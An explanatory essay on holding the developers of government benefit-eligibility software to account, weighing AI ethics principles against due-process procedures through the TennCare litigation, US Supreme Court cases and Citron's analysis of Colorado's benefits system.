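# Ethical principles and due process in holding the developers of government algorithms to account

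## Government decisions by algorithm, ethical principles and due process

Government agencies use software to work out who qualifies for a benefit, flag claims that look fraudulent and score people by the risk they may pose. An automated decision system is software that makes such a decision or influences one made by an official. Some systems apply fixed rules written by programmers, while others use machine learning, which extracts patterns from past cases. The agency is the public body that uses the system to make decisions in its own name. The developer is whoever designs and writes the system, often a private contractor and sometimes the agency's own staff.

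Agencies and developers both publish ethical principles for government algorithms. An ethical principle is a general statement of what a system should respect, such as fairness or transparency, with no procedure or penalty attached. Ben Green (2021), introducing the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, cites an analysis of 36 prominent documents setting out such principles, which counted two from 2014 and sixteen from 2018. People disagree about how much these principles help someone whose benefit has just stopped. A common view is that they help very little unless backed by enforceable procedures, which are required steps that an affected person, a court or a regulator can compel, such as a notice, a statement of reasons, a hearing, a record or a remedy.

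### One decision, from statute to letter

In March 2019, Tennessee introduced a computerised system to determine who was eligible for TennCare, its version of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. People who had lost their coverage sued in 2020. In August 2024, the U.S. District Court (2024) held in *A.M.C. v. Smith* that TennCare had violated their rights under the Medicaid Act and the Constitution.

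Suppose a woman in Tennessee has coverage because she is the parent of a child at home, and the child grows up. She also has a disability, which would qualify her under another category.

Her case starts with legislation. *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2024) explains that before a state ends someone's Medicaid coverage under one category, it must check whether the person qualifies under another. That rule is fairly clear, but when a statute is vaguer, someone later in the process has to decide what it means, often without announcing the decision.

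Next the agency turns the statute into policy by deciding which categories staff should check, what counts as proof of disability, and how many days she has to answer a letter. The resulting manual can narrow the law without anyone noticing. The developer then turns the policy into code, which has to specify what happens in every case, including those the manual doesn't cover. If the programmer leaves out the step from "no longer a parent of a minor" to "check for disability", the software will end her coverage as soon as she fails the first test. The agency would then be applying a rule that no legislator or manager chose. Software does offer procedural regularity, meaning that the same rule, fixed in advance, decides every case, but here it would repeat the same error for everyone in her situation.

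The code also needs data about her income, household and health, much of it from other databases, where a record may be missing or years old. The Nashville radio station WPLN, in *Explained*, described a roughly similar flaw in Tennessee's automatic renewal check, which rejected people because it ignored disability status and other grounds on which they would have qualified. StateScoop reports that the court found both system faults and data faults. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, but anyone who has to correct a fault needs to know which kind it is. An audit trail, which records the data, rules and steps that produced a particular decision, would show this.

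The result may take effect without anyone looking at it. If a caseworker does look, they may still accept it because of what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to go along with a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

Finally, the same system sends the woman a letter. If it says that she no longer qualifies as a parent, it is accurate but nearly useless to her, because it omits the category that nobody checked. *Case Explainer*, from the National Health Law Program, one of the groups that brought the case, lists the notices among the flaws that the court described, along with barriers to legally required hearings. According to Tennessee Lookout's *Federal court*, the state also withheld information that families needed to regain coverage and took months to fix system-wide errors.

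A caseworker who forgets to check the disability category harms only the people whose files they handle. The same omission in code affects everyone whose claim depends on that category, and possibly people in other states. WPLN, drawing on an investigation by Fortune and KFF Health News, put the number of states with similar systems from the same contractor, the consulting firm Deloitte, at around 25 in 2024. The law required Tennessee to check every category and gave claimants the right to a hearing, but they had no dependable way of getting either.

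### Accountability, and what separates a principle from a procedure

Most sets of AI principles include "accountability", usually as a term of praise. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave it a narrower meaning that is more useful here. His paper on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

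Bovens insists on the last condition. The possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from giving out information voluntarily. The consequences need not be formal penalties. An ombudsman who cannot fine anybody may still obtain redress, because parliament can put pressure on the minister, who can put pressure on the agency. Transparency alone does not meet the definition, because publishing documents may give a forum useful information but does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it.

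One of the company principles that Green quotes is that AI systems "should treat all people fairly". This states an aspiration and perhaps identifies an actor, but it provides no forum where the company must answer for its conduct. The company decides for itself whether to explain anything and faces no consequences if it does not. A benefit hearing has an actor, a forum, a duty to explain and possible consequences. The claimant requests the hearing, the agency must attend and defend its decision, and the hearing officer can question the agency's account and restore the payments.

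Enactment, meaning putting a principle into effect through a developer's practice or through law, lies between the two and can be incomplete. A statute that requires agencies to be fair, but gives no claimant, court or regulator a way to invoke it, changes the principle's legal status but barely improves the claimant's position.

Software makes it harder to identify the actor. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021), Michele Loi and Matthias Spielkamp imagine a personnel officer who ranks job applicants with a program she has had little training to use. When asked for her reasons, she gives honest but bad ones, because she does not know that the program is unsuited to the post. Loi and Spielkamp conclude that if the public can demand answers from the administrator but not from the developer, answerability exists in form only. The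 TennCare claimant could face the same difficulty even at a proper hearing, if the official knows only what the screen displays.

Bovens's definition also limits accountability to answering for what an actor has already done, even if the prospect of answering makes the actor more careful beforehand. It does not cover testing a system before anyone uses it, which may do more good than accountability afterward.

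### Due process in two Supreme Court cases

In American law, procedural due process is the government's duty to give a person notice, a chance to be heard and a neutral decision-maker before taking away something the person is entitled to. The leading case on benefits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New York City residents sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments or were about to. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, though he said he did not use drugs.

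When the recipients sued, no rule required notice or a hearing before payments ended. The city then adopted a rule that a caseworker with doubts about a recipient's eligibility had to discuss them with the recipient, and a supervisor had to send a letter giving the reasons for proposing to end payments. The recipient had seven days to request a review by a higher official and could submit a written statement. If that official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped at once, and the recipient could get a full hearing only afterwards.

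The Court had no quarrel with the letter. It objected that recipients could not appear in person before the official who decided, give evidence orally or question adverse witnesses. Many of them could not write well enough to make a case on paper, and the caseworker who had gathered the evidence against them was a poor choice of spokesman. Nor would a later hearing do, since a person whom the agency cuts off by mistake may have nothing to live on while waiting for it. The Court therefore required the following before termination:

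- timely notice with detailed reasons;
- a chance to confront adverse witnesses and to present evidence and arguments orally;
- a lawyer, if the recipient can find one;
- an impartial decision-maker;
- a decision that rests only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing;
- a statement of the reasons and of the evidence behind them.

The Court did not require a full trial or a lawyer supplied by the state. Justice Black, dissenting, complained that the government would have to keep paying money it did not owe until each hearing was over. More than nine million people were on the welfare rolls nationally.

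The founding case on welfare hearings contains an example of a procedure that failed in practice. According to a footnote in the majority opinion, New York's rules already required the later hearing within ten working days of a request, and a decision within twelve more, but counsel conceded at oral argument that officials did not keep to these limits.

Six years later the Court drew back. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote that it had tentatively found him no longer disabled. He disputed this by letter. His benefits ended anyway, and he sued for a hearing beforehand of the *Goldberg* kind. To decide what process a person is due, the Court said, judges should consider three factors:

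1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

This is the *Mathews* test, and Eldridge lost under it. On the first factor, disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court thought he had less at stake than a welfare recipient, although a final decision could take more than a year. On the second, most of these cases depended on written medical reports, and an oral hearing would add little. On the third, the Court expected nearly everyone to ask for a hearing if payments continued until then, and it warned that deserving claimants might end up bearing the expense.

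The dispute over the second factor shows how much an error rate depends on which decisions are counted. When people appealed beyond the agency's own reconsideration, 58.6% of decisions were reversed. Across all denials the figure was 12.2%, or 3.3% when the Court excluded mistakes the agency had corrected on reconsideration. Both lower figures treat every denial that was never appealed as correct. The Court called such statistics relevant but not controlling.

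Justice Brennan's dissent described Eldridge's own hardship, which the averages did not show. The bank had foreclosed on his home, creditors had repossessed the furniture, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

The majority also said that due process rules should follow the risk of error in most cases, not in rare exceptions. This fits software poorly, because a fault may be rare across all claimants yet certain to affect everyone in one small category. The legal scholar Danielle Citron has made a related objection that the test weighs the cost of a safeguard against the benefit to one claimant, when examining a faulty program could protect everyone it affects.

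Other legal systems have counterparts to due process. In English law and the systems descended from it, the counterpart is natural justice, which requires decision-makers to hear the other side and not to judge their own cause. Many European countries require officials to give reasons. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to good administration, which covers being heard, seeing one's file and receiving reasons, though it is addressed to the Union's own institutions. These rights differ in scope and remedy, but all of them entitle a person to demand something specific.

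### Penn's claim, and what would support it

In *Algorithmic Silence* (2021), Jonnie Penn, a historian of science at Cambridge, grants that clearly stated ethical principles would be good, but writes that putting them into law "remains only half the battle". Penn argues that commitments to due process must follow, and somebody must enforce them, or the principles "will be a farce". Penn compares this to the right to a public defender, the lawyer an American court provides for a defendant too poor to hire one. That right means little if the lawyer has too many clients to do the job, which Penn says is now the case in parts of the United States.

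The analogy compares the right to counsel to an ethical principle that has become law, and the defender's time to the notices, hearings and records a claimant would need to use that principle. The two are alike in that a person holds a right that depends on somebody else's work. But a public defender is a procedural safeguard, so the analogy shows something slightly different from what it is often taken to show. An overloaded defender is evidence that a procedure can fail for lack of money and staff, and that adding a hearing may not be enough. The analogy may also be weaker at scale, because a defender has to take clients one at a time, whereas a single correction to a program can repair thousands of decisions. Reviewing the program might therefore accomplish what individual hearings cannot.

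Penn's article does not trace any government system from its stated principles to its results, so the claim needs evidence from elsewhere. The best evidence would come from comparing agencies with similar principles but different procedures, counting how many people each wrongly cut off, how many of those errors were discovered and how long they took to correct. If developers changed their systems because of a published principle when no one could compel them to, that would count against the claim. If errors continued even though claimants had notice, reasons and a prompt hearing, that would show that procedure is insufficient, not that it is unnecessary.

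### Four positions and four questions

People who agree that automated decisions can do serious harm disagree about the remedy. Defenders of ethical principles say that principles guide developers where no law yet applies and supply the content of later laws. Defenders of due process want people to get the same notice, reasons, hearings and records when software makes a decision as when a caseworker does. A third group would place legal duties on developers, because a claimant who can question only the agency may never reach the people who made the mistake. Others want an agency to prove that a system works before using it, and some of them, including Penn, would keep software out of certain decisions altogether.

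Much of their disagreement is about facts. One question is whether stated principles change what developers do. Another is what happened to people where agencies automated decisions without working procedures, as in the benefit scandals in Australia and the Netherlands. A third is whether hearings and human review can catch errors as fast as software makes them, or whether that takes institutional oversight, the review of a whole system before and during its use. The last is whether anyone enforces such procedures where the law already requires them.

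## The case for ethical principles

People who start from principles argue that someone has to decide what a notice or hearing should protect before anyone can design a good one, and that a shared list of principles is a sensible place to record that decision. Few of them think that principles alone are enough.

### The rise of the principles documents

Many of the best-known lists of ethical principles for AI appeared within about two years. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) begins its account with the Asilomar principles of 2017, which came out of a conference in California and were signed by several thousand AI researchers and others. By mid-2018, professional societies, a group in Montreal, a committee of the British House of Lords and Google had published their own. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt,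 2019) put the number of such initiatives at 84 or more, and later surveys found hundreds.

Lists of ethical principles for AI have much in common. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) sorted the 47 principles in six prominent lists under five headings. Four of the headings are the standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), autonomy (leaving people the power to decide) and justice. The fifth, which the paper calls explicability, combines understanding how a system works with knowing who is responsible for how it works. Ethicists call reasoning from a short list of this kind "principlism".

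Agreement at this level may mean less than it seems. Whittlestone and colleagues could not tell whether the drafters had reached the same conclusions independently or had read the same papers. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021), in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, found that public bodies, experts and companies have different priorities, and that a "minimum" list based on how often each principle appears leaves out many disputed principles. According to *Technology Ethics in Action*, the 84 documents in one 2019 review came mainly from the United States and Britain, and none from Africa or South America.

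More governments have since adopted ethical principles through international bodies. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its own principles on artificial intelligence. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the signatories as the 36 members, Romania and five Central or South American countries, including Argentina. By May 2024 the principles had 47 adherents, including the European Union, according to the OECD (2024). In November 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

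### Why begin with principles

One argument is that nobody can judge a procedure without knowing its purpose. Canca (2020) separates core principles, such as respect for autonomy, from instrumental ones, such as transparency and consent, which matter because they protect the core ones. By that reasoning, a notice is also instrumental. The Tennessee letter was accurate but still a bad notice, a judgment that depends on some idea of what notices are for. An agency without that idea can obey a rule about notices by sending more letters. Courts also rely on principles. Judges applying the *Mathews* test must weigh a private interest, but no procedure settles how heavily a year without income should count. Some lawyers value a hearing for the respect it shows a person, whatever the result, which is also an appeal to principle.

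Principles may also help when a programmer writing an eligibility system has to decide how the software handles cases that neither the statute nor the manual covers. That decision depends a good deal on what the programmer habitually cares about. Floridi and colleagues compare obeying the law with playing a game according to its rules, which is different from playing it well. For example, the law requires a patient's consent to treatment. A doctor who believes in patient autonomy makes sure the patient has understood the options, while one who thinks that the doctor knows best just gets the signature, though both have complied. Similarly, a programmer who regards wrongful termination of coverage as a serious harm might send an unforeseen case to a caseworker, while a colleague who thinks mainly about speed would let the default end the coverage. Years of discussing principles in training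 and at work might produce the first programmer's attitude, though posting a list of them will not.

Countries differ over hearings, reasons and remedies, and would struggle to agree on a single procedure. They can agree more easily on what procedures should achieve, which is useful when the same contractor sells software in many countries. But such an agreement can commit them to little. The UNESCO text advises against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the member states include countries known to carry out such surveillance. They could adopt the text because applying it was voluntary.

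Finally, principles can come before legislation and shape it. UNESCO presented its recommendation as a guide to "the construction of the necessary legal infrastructure". By May 2023, governments had reported more than 1,000 policy initiatives in over 70 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*. That figure does not show whether the initiatives helped anyone. Legislation sometimes comes first. In the United States, Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, after the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study, and the Belmont Report set out principles for research on human subjects in 1978.

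### The international texts as they now stand

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), as revised in 2024, is closer to due process than critics of "vague principles" might expect. Under it, those who build or run AI systems should give people harmed by an output the information they need to challenge it. They should also make datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that somebody can analyse the output afterwards. A claimant with that information and that record would be much better off than the woman in Tennessee.

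A person affected by a decision would have nowhere to take a complaint under the OECD's AI principles. The principles list things that people "should" do, with qualifications on several of them. For instance, developers should explain the factors behind a decision in plain language "where feasible and useful", and the developer or the agency will normally decide what is feasible. The principles also may not cover many of the systems that cut people's benefits, because those systems apply fixed eligibility rules. The OECD defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate an output, and it is not obvious that a program applying fixed rules does this.

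UNESCO has created more procedures and tools to support its text. It asks member states to report regularly on their progress, and it offers an ethical impact assessment for particular systems and a readiness assessment for whole countries. CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit 2026* describes a recent readiness assessment, which evaluated India's preparedness to develop and use AI ethically. A country that reports to UNESCO has to give some account of itself, which is a step towards accountability in Bovens's sense. But *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry added to the OECD's policy database in May 2026, describes implementation as voluntary.

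### Carrying one principle into code

Suppose the Tennessee agency had sincerely adopted the principle that its decisions should be explainable. It would first have to turn that principle into a requirement. Floridi and colleagues want people to be able to obtain a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of a decision, but a programmer cannot build that from the phrase alone. The agency's team might specify that every letter ending someone's coverage must list each category the program checked and the result, give the facts the program relied on with their source and date, and state what evidence would change the outcome.

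The team then needs a design that can meet the requirement. A program of fixed rules can log each rule it applies, and the letter can draw on this log, which also serves as an audit trail. A machine-learning model that scores claims for fraud is harder to explain. Developers have tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a score, but these tools may not reveal that a harmless-looking input, such as a postcode, is standing in for race.

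The principles of explainability and accuracy can conflict. The House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to use a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could generate a full and satisfactory explanation for its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues reply that some programs diagnose illness more accurately than doctors but cannot fully explain their diagnoses, and that patients might reasonably want them anyway. The conflict is milder for benefit eligibility, because legislation already sets the criteria and an agency loses little by using only rules it can publish.

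The team could then test the letters by inventing cases with planted errors, including one about a disabled parent whose child has just grown up, and showing the letters for those cases to people like the claimants. If most readers cannot find the error, the letter has failed, even if it looks complete. The team would also need to check that the letter matches what the code did, since a program can attach a clear explanation to the wrong rule.

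Last, a named official reviews the results and decides whether to release the system. This is probably the hardest step, because by then the agency has paid the contractor and announced a launch date. An official who refuses to sign can cite the agency's own principle. But if she signs despite a failed test, the principle gives claimants no way to challenge her decision, and they may never learn about the test.

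Each of these steps involves a new choice. Mittelstadt argues that wide agreement on a principle does not extend to the requirements people derive from it, so the team must justify every choice separately. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) describes two methods principlists use for this: "specification", which narrows a principle until it fits the case, and "balancing", which sets six conditions that any trade-off between principles must meet. Even so, *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) notes that software engineers generally know the principles but run into technical and human obstacles when they try to apply them.

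### Ethics-based auditing

Ethics-based auditing, which Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi set out at Oxford, is the most developed method for checking whether an organisation has done this work. Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, defines it as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with ethical principles fixed in advance. The auditor must be independent of the people who run the system, but may be an outside firm or a separate unit of the same organisation.

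An audit can examine the reasoning behind a system's decisions, its source code or its effects on people, and preferably all three. In Tennessee, an auditor examining the reasoning would have asked why a parent's coverage ended without a check for disability. Reading the code would have revealed the missing step, and counting terminations among people with disabilities would have shown how many it affected. Unlike a hearing, an audit does not require a claimant to complain, which is an advantage because many people who wrongly lose a benefit never appeal. Mökander also stresses timing, because an auditor who examines the design can find a fault before it harms anyone.

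The method's weaknesses are mostly about who controls the audit. The organisation usually chooses the principles, so an audit can show that a program follows the organisation's definition of fairness without showing that the definition is a good one. Auditors need code and data that a contractor may call trade secrets. Those being audited can also cheat, as Volkswagen did when it installed software that manipulated its cars' exhaust emissions during official tests. The method's proponents accept much of this, and want regulators to authorise the auditors and keep the power to impose sanctions.

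There is little evidence on how well ethics auditing works. Mökander spent twelve months observing the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through an audit by an outside firm. He discloses that AstraZeneca also funded his doctorate. He concludes that well-designed audits help organisations identify and reduce some ethical risks, but that they have significant conceptual, technical and institutional limits. He also warns that, without established standards, an audit may do harm by giving a false sense of security. AstraZeneca volunteered for its audit, but a welfare agency under pressure to cut spending might not, and one company's experience is weak evidence of what would happen if it did.

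### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

The AI principles borrow heavily from medical ethics, but Mittelstadt finds four differences between medicine and software in the conditions that make principles useful.

The first difference between medicine and software development is in their aims. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get better, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A private developer owes its main duties to shareholders and has no equivalent of the patient. Mittelstadt accepts that developers may have an implicit commitment to the public when their software serves the public sector. This exception is important for government algorithms, but it fits an agency's own programmers better than a contractor's, and agencies also have budgets to protect.

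Doctors have also built up a shared professional history, revising their codes over generations, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the experiments of Nazi doctors. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, was paternalistic, but the association later gave more weight to patients' autonomy. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared history. They may also never see how their decisions affect people, whereas doctors often do.

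Hospitals have ethics committees, accreditation and earlier cases to help them put principles into practice. Developers have design methods that take values into account, but researchers have tried these mainly in universities, where there is less pressure to finish quickly and make a profit.

The remaining difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and the patient can sue. A programmer expelled from one of the big computing societies can carry on working.

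These differences do not seem equally serious. A profession can acquire a history, and the benefit scandals of the past decade may yet shape public-sector software as Tuskegee shaped medical research. The lack of accountability is harder to overcome, because medicine's other advantages partly depend on accountability. Hospital ethics committees, for example, have influence partly because outside bodies require them. If so, medicine is a better example of the enforced principles Penn wants than of principles succeeding by themselves.

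Mittelstadt recommends binding accountability structures, independent audits and licences for developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those built for the public sector, but he does not propose abandoning principles. He says that if AI ethics led to regulation that put users' vital interests first, the principled approach could be called a success. Some principlists have tried to address the difficulty within their own framework. *P4AI* (2021) adds "enforcement" to the four medical principles, but the term there means that researchers should build their obligations to marginalised communities into their work and hold themselves accountable, so there is still no forum in Bovens's sense.

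### Green's charge and Bietti's warning

Ben Green is harsher, describing technology ethics in *Technology Ethics in Action* as "vague and toothless". The principles are too abstract to settle what anyone should do, and company ethics boards cannot veto projects. He thinks ethics can also do damage through what critics call ethics-washing, where a company adopts the language of ethics to deflect criticism and hold off regulation. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, where four of the 52 members were ethicists. Metzinger's job was to draft "red lines", uses of AI that should be off limits, but industry representatives removed them.

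Most of Green's evidence concerns companies that sell products, so it applies quite well to a benefits agency's contractor but only indirectly to the agency itself. Still, an agency facing a scandal could find a set of principles just as convenient as a company would.

Elettra Bietti, writing in the same special issue, looks for a middle ground between ethics-washing and "ethics-bashing", the habit of dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse it. Bietti seems right to warn against ethics-bashing. A company that calls an unfair product fair has not shown that fairness is useless. Critics need ethics too, because accusing a company of ethics-washing means saying that it has behaved worse than it should. Green would accept most of this. He separates ethics as moral reasoning from the corporate programmes that borrow its name, and says the dispute is over who gets to define it. But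 Bietti's point defends moral reasoning better than it defends published lists of principles, since someone could fully agree with it and still expect such a list to change nothing at a software contractor.

Defenders of the lists can answer the charge of vagueness by writing narrower principles. Whittlestone and colleagues give the example of companies that pledged not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. Outsiders can tell whether a company has kept that pledge, but the pledge covers only one sector, and many people in the field disagree with it. A principle specific enough to guide a programmer will therefore tend to lose some of the international agreement that made principles attractive.

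Some defenders of ethical principles asked from the start for the enforcement that critics say is missing. *AI4People* recommends that governments assess whether courts can redress harm from AI, develop procedures for scrutinising algorithms in court and set up a European oversight agency. It also suggests an ombudsperson and compulsory insurance. According to *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024), many AI ethicists had come to agree that a focus on high-level principles was insufficient at best. So the two sides are closer than the terms "ethics washing" and "ethics bashing" suggest. They still disagree about how much principles achieve while such procedures do not exist or are not working.

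To make their case, defenders of ethical principles must show that principles change conduct even when no one can enforce them. If developers act on a principle only once a court or regulator steps in, the change is due mainly to the procedure. Good evidence would be a team that delayed a launch or gave up a contract because of a published commitment that nobody could have forced it to keep. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme for analysing drone footage, does not provide this evidence on Green's account. Green writes that the company withdrew because its employees objected, wrote its AI guidelines afterwards, and within several years was aggressively pursuing Defense Department contracts again.

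## The case for due process

Defenders of due process argue that a person whose benefits are ended should be able to find out why and contest the decision. The standard version of this argument is Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008). Most of the systems she studied applied fixed rules or matched names between databases. She thought more hearings would not be enough, because the procedures that *Goldberg* required would often fail against software unless agencies rebuilt those procedures.

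### Rulemaking and decisions in the same program

American administrative law has one set of procedures for deciding a person's case and another for making rules. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that property owners in Denver were entitled to a hearing over a special tax, because the city had imposed it on the basis of their particular circumstances. Seven years later the Court refused a hearing over an across-the-board tax, because not everyone affected could have a direct voice. To protect people affected by a general rule, the agency usually has to publish the proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect.

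Citron's central claim is that an automated decision system both decides individual claims and makes rules, without the safeguards that normally apply to either. Its code contains rules that nobody has published or commented on. Programmers can change policy unintentionally when they translate it into code, because programming languages have a much smaller vocabulary than English and programmers often don't know the benefits programme well. In Citron's example, the law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps (federal help with buying food), with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

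Automation can also affect policy before anyone writes code. A legal services worker in Massachusetts told Citron that information technology specialists had talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

### Colorado's benefits system

Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System in September 2004, after a pilot of only twenty days in a few counties. It handled Medicaid, food stamps and welfare payments. State programmers wrote the tables of eligibility rules, and a private vendor, EDS, built the software that applied them, so the state was one of the system's developers.

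By April 2007, according to Citron, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. She drew this figure largely from the state's notes on corrections, so it probably leaves out errors that nobody had noticed. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law. A newspaper reported the problem in May 2005, and the correction came in March 2007. Another rule turned away pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". Some errors favoured claimants, such as one that gave food stamps to college students who did not work the required twenty hours a week. The federal government sought more than $10 million from Colorado for food stamps that the state had wrongly issued.

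Citron puts the total at hundreds of thousands of wrong eligibility decisions and benefit calculations. The state's error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was about 5.5%. The state auditor found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and in 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases. The auditor's percentages are much higher presumably because they include any error in a file, whether or not it changed the payment. The rise in the food stamp error rate after the launch is strong evidence against the new system, but it doesn't show how much of the problem came from bad rules and how much from bad data.

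Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions throughout. They knew about many of its faults because officials had published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around them. Staff sometimes entered fictitious data to make the program produce the right result. This may have helped claimants at the time, but it left false information in their files for anyone who later reviewed their cases.

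### What happens to notices and hearings

One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid coverage in six months. Other people received denials while the agency was still checking their claims. The system showed that it had denied eligibility but not which test the person had failed. It also kept no audit trail, so caseworkers could not look up the reasons for a claimant. For two years the state's website directed people who needed emergency help to a telephone line with nine options, none of which covered food stamps or Medicaid.

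Such failures have continued. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* describes Robert Austin, who was living in his car in El Paso, Texas, with his young daughter in late 2022. He applied for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid for her. They qualified, but the state turned them down, and he called repeatedly without reaching anyone who could explain why. Legal aid lawyers later traced the refusal to the state's eligibility software, another Deloitte product, which had wrongly denied thousands of people.

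Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counted someone as homeless during a temporary stay of up to 90 days in another person's home, and it allowed deductions from a homeless person's income that could increase her food stamps. Colorado's benefits system does not classify the woman as homeless. Perhaps the caseworker misunderstood the stay with her sister, or perhaps a programmer excluded anyone staying with relatives. The actual Colorado system also included a question about whether the applicant was a "beggar", which no federal or state policy required, and her answer to it might be the cause. She should get a hearing if the agency has her facts wrong, and the public should have had a chance to comment if the agency has made a new rule. She cannot tell which has happened,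 so she does not know which procedure to demand.

If the claimant gets a hearing anyway, the officer must be impartial, but courts usually find bias only where an officer has a personal connection to the parties or a stake in the result. An officer who trusts the computer more than the claimant passes that test. Citron expected such trust to be common because of automation bias. The research she relied on dealt mainly with people such as aircraft crews, so applying it to hearing officers was a reasonable inference rather than a finding.

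Going to court may not help much either. Judges normally assess a rule by the reasons the agency gave when making it, and a programmer who did not realise he was making a rule will have recorded no reasons. Citron thinks judges should give such rules no deference. In practice, she writes, these rules get more deference than official ones because they are so hard to find.

### The cost of reading the code

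The woman could make a better case if an expert examined the program and explained it to the hearing officer. But under the *Mathews* test, a court would probably not require this, because the expert would cost far more than one person's food stamps are worth.

Citron objects that this calculation suits an older kind of procedure. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), nine school students challenged their temporary suspensions. Full hearings for them would have been cheap, but the Supreme Court had to consider the expense of full hearings for every student suspended afterwards. With software, most of the expense comes at the start, in deciphering the program. Once somebody has found and corrected an error, every later claimant benefits at almost no extra cost. A court that considers a single claim therefore counts the whole cost of the expert and only a tiny fraction of the benefit. Citron wants courts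 to count the benefit to every claim the program will decide.

This change is smaller than it may appear, because the Court in *Mathews* already counted the cost of extra hearings across the whole disability programme. Citron asks judges to count the gains in the same way. Her argument is strongest for the first serious examination of a program's code. An expert may find nothing wrong, and the tenth expert to read the same code will probably add little, so a court would still need some reason to suspect a fault before ordering an examination.

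### Citron's remedies

Citron wants every system to keep an audit trail that records the facts it used, who entered them and the rule it applied at each small step, so that the agency can give the claimant its actual reasons instead of an empty notice. She would make audit trails compulsory, because a contractor trying to save money will be tempted to leave them out. Australia had already adopted the practice. A detailed record might also help a hearing officer question particular steps, which is hard when the screen shows only a result.

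To counter automation bias, she proposes training hearing officers in how computers fail and requiring them to explain in writing any reliance on the system, including which computer-generated facts or legal findings they based the decision on. Courts would then not have to inquire into an officer's state of mind, which they are reluctant to do. However, an officer could still write the same paragraph in every case.

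Citron proposes testing to catch policy that has been mistranslated into code. Independent experts on the benefits programme would invent test cases, including complicated and unusual ones, and work out the correct results. The agency would run these cases through the software before launch, during its introduction and whenever policy changed, and contracts would require the software to pass. Even a small test can reveal errors. In a 2007 audit in Texas, the state's system gave the wrong answer on food stamp eligibility in four out of six test cases. Developers tend to leave testing until the end of a project, when the money is running out. Citron also raises the possibility of keeping the test cases secret, so that vendors cannot write code just to pass them.

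To restore public comment, Citron wants vendors to publish their source code and agencies to set up boards where claimants and others can comment on a system's design. She says an agency that needs a new rule should consult its programmers before publishing the proposal, so that the public sees the precise rule the code will apply. Agencies should also consider not automating internal guidance that has never been through public comment. Vendors often claim their code as a trade secret. Texas gave a different reason when it refused a request for its system's data model, saying this would reveal confidential information about clients. Citron finds this unpersuasive, because the part of the code that sets out eligibility rules contains nothing about any particular client.

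Citron's remaining proposal is to limit what agencies automate. A speed limit of fifty miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, which someone has to interpret in the circumstances. Software can apply only rules, so Citron would leave a decision to a person where the law says that an official "may" act or lets people plead extenuating circumstances. In Florida, for example, caseworkers interviewed people by telephone to decide whether hardship justified extending their cash assistance, then entered the decision into the state's system. Citron accepts that such discretion can let in prejudice, and she prefers automation where consistency matters more than judgement or where human bias is the bigger risk.

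Only some of these remedies would help a claimant at her own hearing. Testing, published code and review boards are forms of institutional oversight that would operate whether or not anyone appealed. Citron describes her model as a partial replacement for adversarial justice, in which each side argues its case. Her proposal therefore goes well beyond adding notices and hearings.

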